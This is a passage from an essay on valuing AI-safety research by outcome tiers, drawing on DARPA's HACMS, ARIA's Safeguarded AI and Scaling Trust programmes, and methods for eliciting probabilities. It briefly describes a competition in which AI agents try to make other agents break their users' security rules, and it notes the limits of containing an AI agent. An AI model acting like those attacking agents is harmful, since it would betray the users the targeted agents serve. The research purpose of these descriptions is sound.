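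The HACMS teams avoided most of that work. They used seL4 to keep programs apart, and wrote new software in languages that rule out many common security flaws. DARPA (2025) reports that they rewrote about 80,000 lines of the quadcopter's code using formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such guarantees, though those lines may not all have a proof as thorough as seL4's. The teams then applied the approach to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, and left some of its software unverified.

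At the end of the programme, the red team attacked the helicopter while it was flying with two test pilots on board. They compromised some of its subsystems but could not affect its safe operation. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since, which is encouraging, though how encouraging depends on how many capable people have tried. The guarantees covered only specified properties of the software, and could not show that the sensors were accurate or that every authorised command was a good one.

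### What a part is worth without the rest

The camera attack shows how much the value of improving one part can depend on the others. In the ordinary quadcopter, making the radio software more secure would have achieved little while attackers could still get in through the camera. Isolation is valuable partly because it makes such improvements worthwhile. Once a microkernel keeps the camera separate, the radio software is worth securing even if the camera software is still full of flaws.

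Some parts are useful even if the larger project fails. seL4 protects a vehicle from hackers whether or not anyone solves AI alignment. It could also help contain an AI agent, but it could not stop the agent from misusing the access it has been given. Its value to alignment is therefore much smaller than its value to computer security, and an evaluator should decide which to count.

Other components do little until the rest of the plan exists. To train a model against an estimate of how often it would cause a catastrophe, ARC needs more than an estimator. It also needs a mathematical description of the inputs the model will receive and a definition of catastrophe that an algorithm can apply. An excellent estimator without a good definition could still measure simpler things, but it could not make a model safe in the way ARC intends. The probability of getting all the parts together is a separate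 question.

Work on one component can also reduce the effort the next project needs. The people who verified seL4 expected that a similar kernel would need about 6 person-years of proof work instead of 20, because the tools and methods already existed. HACMS depended on this kind of reuse. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on the open-source quadcopter, and vehicle experts then applied them to the helicopter, which only Boeing's engineers could access. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, a company on the team, considered proof with tools that work on other systems "the important result from the program", according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). DARPA has since made the tools public, and parts of government and industry use them. Computerworld put the cost of the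 aircraft project at $18 million over four and a half years, which is much better value if it paid for reusable tools as well as one safer helicopter.

### A simple model of transfer

An evaluator can combine a result's present and future value in one formula:

value = *s* × *V*ₛ + *V*₀

Here *s* is the probability that the result scales to the systems people care about, *V*ₛ is its value if it does, and *V*₀ is its value in the setting where it already holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result about small networks is worth 1 unit today as a research tool. It has a 10% chance of leading to a partial guarantee for deployed systems, which is worth 40 units. Then

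value = 0.10 × 40 + 1 = 5

This is one way to get the 5 units for a restricted setting in the invented example. Four of those units depend on scaling. If *s* were 1%, the result would be worth 1.4 units, and if *s* were 30%, it would be worth 13.

It is easy to count the same success twice, because the invented example already includes a 5% chance that the project reaches a partial guarantee itself. The 10% here must refer only to what happens after the project has stopped at the restricted setting, for example if another group builds on its work. It should also include only the probability that the result adds. If there were a 4% chance of the same guarantee without the result, only 6 percentage points would count, and the result's value would fall to 3.4 units. *V*ₛ should be the value left after paying for the later work.

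*s* is the hardest number to estimate because each result depends on different conditions. For prover-estimator debate, *s* is largely the probability that its assumptions hold for frontier systems and the questions their developers care about. ARC's algorithm for random networks needs a substantial extension before it applies to trained ones. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the group's plan into two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding the explanations is manageable. He also sees a significant chance that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Small models are useful for this because they take few resources to test, and repeated failure on a network with 432 parameters is a reason to lower *s*.

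HACMS is weak evidence for a high value of *s*, even though its methods moved from a hobbyist's quadcopter to a full-sized helicopter and, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the seL4 team's project page, a military transport truck. The same page reports that in 2023 DARPA picked HACMS as its most impactful programme from ten years earlier, and a programme chosen for its success is a poor guide to how often such work transfers. The helicopter also posed much the same problem as the quadcopter, with more software and a different owner, whereas a trained network contains structure that ARC's algorithm for random networks was not designed to handle.

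## How do ARIA's programme theses describe intermediate outcomes?

ARIA, the British public research funder, publishes a thesis for each programme that states what the programme aims to show and why. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, has had two theses. Both describe several degrees of success but define them differently.

David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's first director and the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote the original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). In it, he proposed that people and frontier AI models should together build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out what another AI's actions would do in the real world and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Like the guarantee for the water-treatment plant, the gatekeeper would rely on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

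### Three demonstrations

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas. Each would end in a demonstration that answers a common objection.

| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Experts who aren't mathematicians use a tool to model and specify systems such as power grids and epidemics |
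| Machine learning | Training an AI to meet such a specification would not be competitive | In simulation, an AI controller with a verified limit on its risk performs better than uncertified ones and copes better with adverse events |
| Applications | Companies would use mainstream AI anyway | An organisation runs a safeguarded system in production |

Dalrymple thought success in any one area would make the programme valuable, and success in all three would show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". The tool would be a component-level success, the simulated controller a result in a restricted setting, and the production system a partial guarantee for a deployed system. Distinguishing these outcomes is much more informative than using a single definition of success. But the thesis does not specify how much more the third demonstration is worth than the first, or what two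 out of three would be worth.

It also matters how much the demonstrations depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three has a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 87.5% and the chance of all three is 12.5%. If they all succeed or fail together, both chances are 50%. The applications teams were supposed to build on the other two areas, so the outcomes were probably partly correlated.

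### Smaller steps within each area

For applications, Dalrymple wanted problems that come in a range of sizes, labelled *n*₁ to *n*₅. For an electricity grid, the size might be the number of power stations, batteries and cables in the model. The problem is almost trivial at *n*₁ and tricky but mathematically manageable at *n*₂. At *n*₃ it is of practical interest, but existing methods already handle it routinely. At *n*₄ it is at the limit of what seems practical, and solving it at *n*₅ would be "a game-changer".

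An outsider can easily check these steps once somebody fills in the sizes, but the steps probably differ greatly in value. A controller that reaches *n*₃ adds only the guarantee to something grid operators can already do, while one that reaches *n*₅ also adds a new ability.

The programme as a whole aimed for a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The AI had to improve on current operations in both performance and robustness, and the domain had to be one where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. That value depends on full deployment, and a proof of concept is only partial progress towards it.

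Dalrymple also listed criteria that make a domain easier. Scientists should broadly understand it, it should be predictable in principle, and its difficulty should come mainly from having many moving parts. Choosing such a domain raises the probability of success, but success there shows less about AI systems that deal with the whole economy.

The machine-learning area took its steps from the verification scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. An early text of the thesis called for proofs of sound bounds (Level 9). A later text with the same version number accepts Levels 7 to 9, so the area could also succeed with an estimate that becomes accurate only if the computation runs long enough. Dalrymple explained the change by saying it was uncertain whether AI could find the proofs. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets Level 8 as the minimum for a strong guarantee, so a Level 7 result would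 meet the programme's target without meeting that standard. An evaluator who had estimated the area's chance of success from the early text should have raised that estimate after the change and lowered the value assigned to success.

### How the largest payoff was supposed to work

Most of the benefit Dalrymple hoped for would come indirectly from the demonstrations. If they convinced the world that AI with quantitative guarantees was achievable soon and would be profitable in the meantime, rival developers might agree to build only that kind of AI until the most dangerous period was over. The thesis quantifies this idea.

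| | Years of research needed | Economic value in the meantime, as a share of unconstrained AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 | 3% |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 20% or 16.9% |

The last cell has two figures because the description of the thesis's chart gives 20% and the appendix gives 16.9%. The difference barely affects the results.

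In an appendix, Dalrymple uses a simple game to turn these numbers into incentives. Two rivals each choose between safe and mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both. Winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1, and losing to such an AI is worth 0.1. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and safe AI has a 0.6% chance. A rival who chooses safe AI while the other chooses mainstream AI has only a 5% chance of winning.

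Safe AI is also worth less, because its developers give up most of the economic benefit for *T* years. If *a* is the share of the benefit they keep during those years, the share they keep overall is

*a*(1 − *γᵀ*) + *γᵀ*

where *γ* is 1/1.0533, because the model discounts each future year by 5.33%, the US federal funds rate when Dalrymple was writing. With *T* = 10 and *a* = 16.9%, the years after the wait account for 59.5% of all the value and the wait adds another 6.8%, so safe AI keeps about 66%. The payoffs to each rival are then as follows.

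| Own choice | Other rival chooses safe | Other rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both choose mainstream, there is a 50% chance of an accident. Otherwise each is equally likely to win or lose, so the payoff is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.275. If both choose safe, neither gains by switching, because the payoff is 0.66 for staying and 0.51 for switching. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. The game has a second stable outcome, in which both choose mainstream because neither trusts the other.

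The same formulas give payoffs for the other rows of Dalrymple's forecast. The 20-year case below is an invented example of what a less successful programme might achieve.

| Case | Both choose safe | Switching to mainstream while the other stays safe | Both choose mainstream | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception: 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Neither wants a deal |
| Invented: 20 years, 3% | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Both would gain from a deal, but each would break it |
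| Perception after success: 13 years, 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | A deal can hold |
| Reality after success: 10 years, 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | A deal can hold |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the shorter wait. Cutting the wait from 30 years to 13 would be enough to change the rivals' choice even if the economic share stayed at 3%, whereas raising the share to 6% would change nothing if the wait were still 30 years. A programme that convinced everyone that the research would take 20 years would close more than half of the gap between 30 years and 13, but the rivals in this game would still choose mainstream AI. Dalrymple's thesis therefore combines demonstrations that are each valuable on their own with a final payoff that arrives only past a threshold.

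Even past that point, the deal is fragile. Rivals act on what they believe, so the 13-year row matters more than the 10-year row, and in that row staying in the deal is worth only 0.53, against 0.50 for leaving. Each rival would need to be about 87% confident that the other would choose safe AI before choosing it too. With the 10-year figures, 57% would be enough.

The result also depends on the assumed 50% chance of an accident. Dalrymple derived this figure from a mathematical rule for expressing as little confidence as possible about two outcomes, and did not present it as a forecast. With the 13-year figures, a deal can hold only if the rivals think mainstream AI has at least a 47% chance of causing an accident. The result is just as sensitive to the discount rate. At 1% a year, a rate the thesis also considers, the required chance falls to about 12%. The model is useful for showing which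 beliefs a successful programme would have to change, but it is a weak basis for estimating how likely cooperation is.

### The plan changes

ARIA began funding all three areas. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on applications, two of them led from Oxford. For machine learning, ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

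In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area before choosing a winner. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the area was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, making a dedicated team much less valuable. He told colleagues it was "more likely than not" that ARIA would select no team. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't simply stop, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

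None of the five outcomes in the invented example describes this well. The area produced no trained controller, so on a ladder written in 2024 it would be rated "nothing usable", the same as a failed project. But the research had lost value because other people were likely to do it, not because it had failed. In that example, a component worth 1 unit would add only 0.2 if there were an 80% chance that AI companies would soon build it themselves. The same progress in AI made the tools more valuable, because more capable AI could make better use of them.

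ARIA then changed the applications area, which had aimed to show a safer way to deploy AI in places such as power grids, as an alternative to giving everyone access to a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. ARIA dropped a planned second funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, though it let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became a technical adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, took over as director.

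Within two years, the programme had dropped one of its three original demonstrations and changed the subject of another. A 2024 estimate of the chance of achieving all three would now be hard to judge, because the programme stopped attempting the original set.

### Scope and scale

The second thesis appeared in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that it replaced the first because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The new thesis drops the game model, and with it the largest payoff in the original plan. It now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce far more formally verified software and hardware than people could produce alone.

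Ammann measures progress along two axes. One is scope, the range of systems that researchers can model and verify. Scope grows as they move from a program that does one thing at a time to several that run at once, from software to the chips it runs on, or from predictable machines to physical systems with random disturbances and neural networks inside them. The widest scope includes systems so poorly understood that researchers can't assign exact probabilities to their behaviour and have to use ranges of probabilities instead.

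Scale is how close a verified result is to real use. The steps below are Ammann's, and the examples use a hypothetical server that lets people log in remotely.

| Step in scale | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Toy examples and isolated lemmas | A proof about a simplified login procedure |
| Verified components | A proof about the code that reads incoming messages |
| Subsystems | A proof about everything involved in checking a user's identity |
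| System-level properties | A proof that nobody can get into the server without valid credentials |
| Maintained codebases | Engineers keep the proofs valid as they update the server |
| Artefacts that survive change, integration and attack | The server stays secure in real networks while skilled hackers try to break in |

This is close to an outcome ladder, and most of it is easier to check than the earlier promise of a path to safe transformative AI. DARPA's helicopter partly completed the last step when it withstood hackers during a flight. That step still needs a definition, since a server might survive one week of attacks and fail in the second.

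The two axes, like the three scales in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, don't combine into a single ranking. Ammann doesn't say how to weigh one axis against the other, so an evaluator who wants a total score has to choose the weights.

Ammann also describes three kinds of impact. Direct impact comes from the verified systems the programme funds, starting with cybersecurity. Ecosystem impact comes from what other people build with the programme's open-source tools. Discursive impact comes from changing what engineers, standards bodies and governments believe is possible, and therefore what they attempt. She expects the most important applications to appear after the programme ends.

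One result can create value by all of these routes. A verified login server could protect its users, provide code that other projects reuse, and lead a regulator to ask for proofs. An evaluator should add these benefits together under a single tier. Giving each route its own row and probability, as if only one could happen, would understate the result's value. The benefits that Ammann expects to matter most are also the hardest to measure. In 2027 an outsider will be able to check whether hackers broke the server, but it will take longer to find out whether the server changed anyone's ambitions, and any change will be difficult to attribute to ARIA.

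### A ladder inside a single project

The clearest tiers appear in ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026), which accompanied the new thesis. ARIA favours projects with a "tractability ladder", whose early targets are useful in themselves and also build the abilities needed for harder ones. One example involves SSH, the protocol administrators use to control computers remotely.

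At a minimum, a team would verify the SSH server code that reads incoming data, sets up a secure connection and checks who is logging in. A more ambitious version would add the code that runs several channels over one connection. The stretch goal is a complete SSH server that could replace existing ones without other changes. An attacker who has not logged in can reach only the code in the minimum version, so that version could deliver much of the security benefit if somebody built it into a working server. The call describes the threat and the properties to prove in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether a team had succeeded.

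Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, an independent red team attacks the result for one week, and in the last week they choose the next target with ARIA. Choosing a new target each cycle lets teams aim higher as AI improves. But a team could meet every target by choosing easy ones, so knowing that it met a target is not very informative without a record of what the target was. ARIA must approve each target, which should make easy targets less likely.

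Under the call, ARIA will judge results on the proof and also on whether the specification is complete, how realistic the assumed attacks are, how well the system holds up against the red team, and whether anyone is likely to adopt it. A flawless proof about a server that nobody installs would therefore count as only a partial success. The call sets no weights for these criteria, so two assessors could rank the same projects differently.

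ARIA had expected to spend £20 million on three to six teams and a red team. Its programme page now lists eight projects sharing £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The call set 1 September 2026 as the start date, so the first cycle would have ended in late October. The page describes the projects' aims but gives no red-team results. ARIA is still accepting proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

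One applications team from the earlier work, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with companies to test AI tools. The result so far is roughly a component, with some evidence that customers want the rest. The theory projects are together meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the programme's modelling languages. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks each one as active or closed, but "closed" could mean that the researchers solved the problem, found that it was impossible or ran out of time. A funder that sees success as a matter of degree could easily publish a graded result for each project, which would give evaluators of later programmes some data.

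### No probabilities for the tiers

Neither Safeguarded AI thesis gives a probability for any level of programme success. The probabilities in the 2024 document are for other things, such as accidents in the game model or the risk that a specification allows. The closest estimate is Dalrymple's "more likely than not", which he gave after losing confidence in the plan and which was about whether ARIA would choose a team.

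Ammann urges caution because AI is improving at an uncertain rate, which makes it hard to forecast how far verification will spread, and because the programme intends to keep revising what counts as ambitious. This is a fair argument against treating any single forecast as fixed, but a less convincing reason to publish none, since a dated forecast would show how much expectations had changed by each revision. If the programme had published an estimate in 2024 of how much the machine-learning area would add, outsiders could have assessed the 2025 decision much more easily.

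The documents also give no values for the lower tiers. The amounts of money they do give are for complete success or mature use. The new thesis seeks applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once widely deployed. The cybersecurity call cites a European Commission estimate that cyberattacks cost £5 trillion in 2020, and attributes 30–40% of such costs to attacks on code alone, without tricks such as phishing. It concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least £1 trillion a year.

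At that value, even with a 0.002% chance of a robust solution, one year's expected benefit would cover the £20 million. Almost any proposal would pass this test, so ARIA can't use the figure to choose between a verified SSH server and a verified firewall. To choose, ARIA would need to know what each would be worth if the rest of the world's software stayed the same.

### The same pattern in Scaling Trust

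Another ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, concerns AI agents that negotiate and make agreements on people's behalf. It aims to give these agents cryptographic tools and secure hardware so they can deal with strangers safely. Its thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), includes a four-level ladder for the part of an agent that reasons about security.

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Assistant | Helps a person make security decisions |
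| 2. Orchestrator | Plans and carries out tasks with known security methods |
| 3. Engineer | Designs and builds complex security protocols by itself |
| 4. Researcher | Discovers new cryptographic methods and new kinds of weakness |

The four levels measure how capable one component is. The thesis describes success for the whole programme separately, and that description includes real demonstrations, evidence that the tools are trustworthy, and adoption by industry. These items have no order, and the main text gives no probability for any of them or for any of the levels. It also doesn't connect the two lists, so a reader can't tell whether industry adoption would need a Level 4 agent or only a Level 2 one.

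Scaling Trust plans to produce numerical scores during the programme through a public competition, the Arena. Agents will carry out tasks while other agents try to make them break their users' security rules. Each agent will get one score for completing tasks and another for keeping to the rules. These scores can show steady improvement that a four-level scale would miss. They could also show that a more advanced agent is a worse product, for example if it designs a new protocol but leaks its user's medical records while negotiating.

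## How are probabilities and values assigned to tiers?

To calculate an expected value from tiers like ARIA's, a funder has to supply the probabilities and values. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to get estimates from people that don't depend on how they were asked.

### From one tier to the next

An evaluator starts by setting a test and a deadline for each tier. In the invented example, the deadline could be the end of 2031. A component would count if an outside group had used it in published work by then. A result in a restricted setting would need independent researchers to confirm it on a trained model, and a partial guarantee would have to cover a named property of an AI system in public use. The full goal is the hardest to test, so the evaluator might have to name a panel in advance and accept its verdict. Excluding later results penalizes slow projects, but without a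 deadline nobody could show that a forecast was wrong. Each project counts only at the highest tier it has reached by the deadline.

The evaluator then estimates the chance of reaching each tier, given that the project has reached the one below. People can debate these conditional chances more usefully than a tiny overall chance of solving alignment. For example, they can debate whether a team that already had a partial guarantee for deployed systems would go on to reach the full goal. Multiplying the conditional chances up to a given tier gives its exceedance probability, the probability of reaching that tier or any higher one.

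| Tier (invented figures) | Chance, given the tier below | Exceedance probability | Value added over the tier below | Probability × added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A component | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| A result in a restricted setting | 45% | 18% | 4 | 0.72 |
| A partial guarantee for deployed systems | 1/3 | 6% | 35 | 2.10 |
| The full goal | 1/6 | 1% | 960 | 9.60 |
| **Total** | | | | **12.82** |

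The total comes from the formula

EV = Σ P(at least tier *k*) × (*vₖ* − *vₖ₋₁*)

where *vₖ* is the value of tier *k* and *v₀* is zero. A project that ends with a partial guarantee collects 1 unit for the component, 4 more for the restricted setting and another 35 for the guarantee, which makes 40. Each of these amounts counts with the probability that the project gets at least that far. Subtracting neighbouring exceedance probabilities gives back the original figures (6% − 1% = 5% for the partial guarantee), so the total is the same 12.82 units as before.

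The total is most sensitive to the first conditional chance, because every later tier depends on it. Halving that chance from 40% to 20% would lower the total to 6.41, while halving the last one from 1/6 to 1/12 would lower it to 8.02.

Each conditional probability should be estimated for the team as it would be after the earlier success. A team with a partial guarantee has shown that its approach works on a real system, and probably has more money and better staff than it does today, so the 1/6 should be that team's chance of reaching the next tier. Evaluators can easily imagine today's team at every step instead. They then multiply several chances that are too low and get a far lower probability for the full goal than the evidence supports.

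### Choosing a unit of value

An evaluator could take a typical component as the unit and set the other values by comparison. If a result in a restricted setting is worth 5 components, a partial guarantee 8 such results, and the full goal 25 partial guarantees, the full goal is worth 5 × 8 × 25 = 1,000 units. To compare the agenda's total value with its cost, the evaluator also needs a price per unit. A funder who would pay $500,000 for a typical component should value the agenda's total of 12.82 units at $6.41 million.

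People are not very consistent at such comparisons. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers how valuable nine grants had turned out to be relative to each other. In one method, the researchers looked at pairs of grants and estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. Five researchers used both methods, which produced 45 pairs of 90% confidence intervals, each pair from the same researcher judging the same grant. In 19 of those pairs, the intervals didn't overlap.

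The researchers then saw their two sets of answers side by side, gave a best guess, and revised it after an hour's discussion. Their final estimates mostly overlapped. Sempere treats this as a weak sign of accuracy, since people may converge through social pressure as well as by sharing what they know. Some of the overlap also means very little, because one researcher's interval for one grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would overlap with almost any reasonable answer. Sempere thought most of the other intervals were too narrow.

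Many of the researchers gave most of the total value to one grant; before the discussion, one assigned 71% to a grant for research on the global politics of AI. When values are this concentrated, an error in the largest one matters more than errors in all the others combined. In the invented example, the largest value is 1,000. An evaluator should estimate it in at least two ways, for instance by comparing the full goal directly with a component as well as by multiplying 5, 8 and 25.

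The whole exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere recommends it for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but for important decisions prefers an explicit model of how a grant would have its effect.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The grant adds the full 12.82 units only if nobody would otherwise produce any of these results by the date. Usually another funder might pay for the project, or another group might do similar work. The evaluator should therefore estimate the exceedance probabilities both with and without the grant, and value only the difference. If the chances of somebody reaching each tier without the grant are 30%, 12%, 4% and 0.7%, the same formula gives 8.90 units, so the grant adds 3.92 units.

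Sempere's article includes a worked example of this kind for the politics grant. It assumes a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it in that case. The grant's recipients then raise the chance that it goes well from 50% to 55%. Multiplying 12%, 30%, 90% and the 5-point increase gives a reduction in existential risk of about 0.16 percentage points. The article gives 0.081 percentage points because it also multiplies by the original 50%. That factor should not be included, since the 5 points are already the difference between the two probabilities. The 5 points are the least certain input, and Sempere thought a better estimate could be below 0.5 points.

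A project's chance of success can be a poor guide to how much a grant would add. FutureSearch's *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes 18 AI safety proposals seeking money on 31 July 2026. The company's AI forecaster estimated how likely each was to achieve a specific kind of outside uptake by the end of 2028 if a donor gave none, part or all of the requested money.

| Project | Outcome | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
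|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Abram Demski's Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% |

Timaeus is more likely to succeed, but the donation to Demski would raise the probability of success by 11 percentage points instead of 3, for about a quarter of the money. The forecasts leave out how much each outcome is worth, so they can't establish which grant is better. They also come from automated web research, and nobody contacted the applicants. Still, asking for forecasts at several funding levels is an easy way to get the probabilities needed to calculate how much a grant adds.

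### When the outcomes don't form a ladder

Some projects, like Dalrymple's original plan for Safeguarded AI, consist of parts that can succeed in any order. Suppose a project has three components, each with a 30% chance of success and worth 2 units alone, and earns a bonus of 500 units if all three succeed. The components' individual payoffs have an expected value of 3 × 0.30 × 2 = 1.8 units, however their chances of success are related. The expected value of the bonus depends on how likely all three are to succeed together.

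| How the components are related (invented figures) | Chance that all three succeed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| All three never succeed together | 0% | 1.8 |
| Independent | 2.7% | 15.3 |
| Partly linked | 10% | 51.8 |
| All succeed or all fail | 30% | 151.8 |

Every row is consistent with three separate forecasts of 30%, so a funder who collects only those forecasts can't tell a project worth 1.8 units from one worth 151.8. The evaluator has to ask for the joint chance that all three components succeed, and conditional questions are again the easiest way to get it. If the first component has a 30% chance of success, the second has a 50% chance given that the first succeeds, and the third has a two-thirds chance given that both succeed, the joint chance is 0.30 × 0.50 × 2/3 = 10%.

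Components tend to succeed together when they rely on the same theory or the same people, or when better AI would make all of them easier. They can also compete, since a team that spends its whole budget on the first component is less likely to finish the third.

### Asking reviewers for outcomes instead of a score

Funders mostly don't ask for these numbers. At the US National Institutes of Health, reviewers of the largest grant programme score a proposal from 1 to 9 on five criteria, then give an overall score, weighing the criteria however they like. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, point out that this lets a reviewer dismiss a valuable but unlikely result without stating its value or probability. Some evidence suggests that reviewers focus on what could go wrong. In an experiment with mock proposals, *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* found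 that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that peer review penalises risk more in novel areas of research and for inexperienced investigators.

Under the alternative that Franzoni and Stephan propose, a reviewer names a project's main possible outcome and any secondary one, gives each a value from 0 to 100, and estimates each one's probability separately. The funder, not the reviewer, then calculates the overall score. For experimental work, the probability is the chance that what the researchers are looking for exists, multiplied by the chance that their method would find it if it did. Christiano's two bets on ARC's plan have the same form.

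Their main example is IceCube, a detector in the South Pole ice for subatomic particles called neutrinos. The team put an early version in ice that was too shallow and full of bubbles, but realised that they had still built the world's most sensitive detector of exploding stars. Drilling the holes also taught glaciologists about deep ice. A reviewer who considered only the main goal would have given these results no value.

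Franzoni and Stephan's printed formula for the overall score appears to count some value twice. Suppose the main outcome is worth 80 and has a 20% chance, and the secondary one is worth 30 and has a 50% chance. The expected value is 16 + 15 = 31, which already includes the cases where both happen. The printed formula adds another (80 + 30) × 0.20 × 0.50 = 11. An extra term is correct only if the outcomes are worth more together than separately, as with the three components, and then it should contain only that additional value.

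Franzoni and Stephan don't think reviewers can always give meaningful probabilities. A 20% estimate based on a method's past success rate is very different from a reviewer's guess of 20%, but both produce the same score. They suggest that reviewers state how much they know about the subject, and that funders set aside proposals nobody can judge and handle them differently, for example by paying first for a feasibility test. Much ambitious alignment research would probably fall into that group. They also leave open whether their method would lead to better choices than the existing one, which only experiments could settle.

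### Betting on alignment projects

Prediction markets are another source of probabilities. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes how the start-up used them in autumn 2025 to choose alignment projects for a training programme in Cambridge. Traders bet on how nine proposals would turn out if Geodesic selected them, and the company planned to run the best from each of three groups. The outcomes were easy to check and had dates. Traders bet on whether a project would produce a paper within nine months and, if it did, whether a leading conference would accept the paper within six months and whether it would get ten citations within a year. Two other questions covered posts on the forum LessWrong and the votes they received.

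These questions form short sequences, with each later step conditional on the one before, but Geodesic planned to rank the projects by the average of the market probabilities. That can favour the wrong project. Suppose one proposal has an 80% chance of producing a paper and a 50% chance of acceptance if it does, while another has chances of 40% and 95%. The second has the higher average, 67.5% against 65%, but the first is twice as likely to produce a paper. Multiplying the two chances avoids this mistake because it gives the probability of an accepted paper, which is slightly higher for the first proposal (40% against 38%).

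The outcomes also measure attention from other researchers, which is only loosely related to making AI safer. The citation question can stay open until September 2027, so even this small test takes almost two years.

Markets can be badly wrong about the size of an outcome. Optimism, a blockchain network, chose some of the projects it funded using a market's forecasts of how much money users would deposit in them. A commenter on Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* compared a predicted increase of about $239 million with an actual increase of about $31 million. A market with errors that large might still rank projects correctly, but calculating an expected value requires accurate estimates of the amounts.

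Judges can also value results after the fact. Astral Codex Ten's *impact market mini grants results* reports on 18 forecasting projects whose investors hoped to sell their stakes to grantmakers later. Five judges assessed each project's final worth. Some projects had collapsed, and others were worth far more than investors had expected. A funder who did the same for alignment projects would learn whether its values for the middle tiers were reasonable.

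### How the list of tiers changes the answer

Adding a tier to a ladder can raise the probability people assign to the outcomes that tier describes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence. They think people start by dividing the probability evenly among the categories they are given, then adjust too little for what they know.

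Even specialists' probabilities can depend on how the outcomes are divided into ranges. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment in which members of the Decision Analysis Society forecast the society's size in five years. One group saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one above that, while the other saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability given to more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

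People who know the subject are less affected by how the outcomes are divided. Business students estimated the chance that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below, a range that was either one of four categories or split into three of the four. For the NASDAQ, which they knew fairly well, the median estimate was 25% with one category and 50% with three. For the Jakarta index, which they knew nothing about, the medians were 25% and 75%, exactly what dividing the probability evenly among the four categories would give. Forecasts about solving alignment may be more like those for the Jakarta index.

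A recent replication suggests that effects of this kind are real but smaller than the early experiments implied. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) tested 603 Americans on a related effect, in which the wording of a question suggests either two possibilities or many, and found it in most of the scenarios. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that only one of eleven estimated effects matched the original, and seven were in the same direction but smaller.

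*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the bias as a weighted average of what a person believes and an even split. Applied to the medians above, the model gives the even split a weight of about 25% for the decision analysts, 50% for the NASDAQ and 100% for Jakarta. The next table assumes a weight of only 10% and an evaluator whose real beliefs are those in the invented example.

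| What the evaluator answers (invented figures) | Partial guarantee | Full goal | Value of intermediate tiers | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real beliefs, no bias | 5% | 1% | 2.82 | 12.82 |
| Two categories: full goal or not | – | 5.9% | – | 59.00 |
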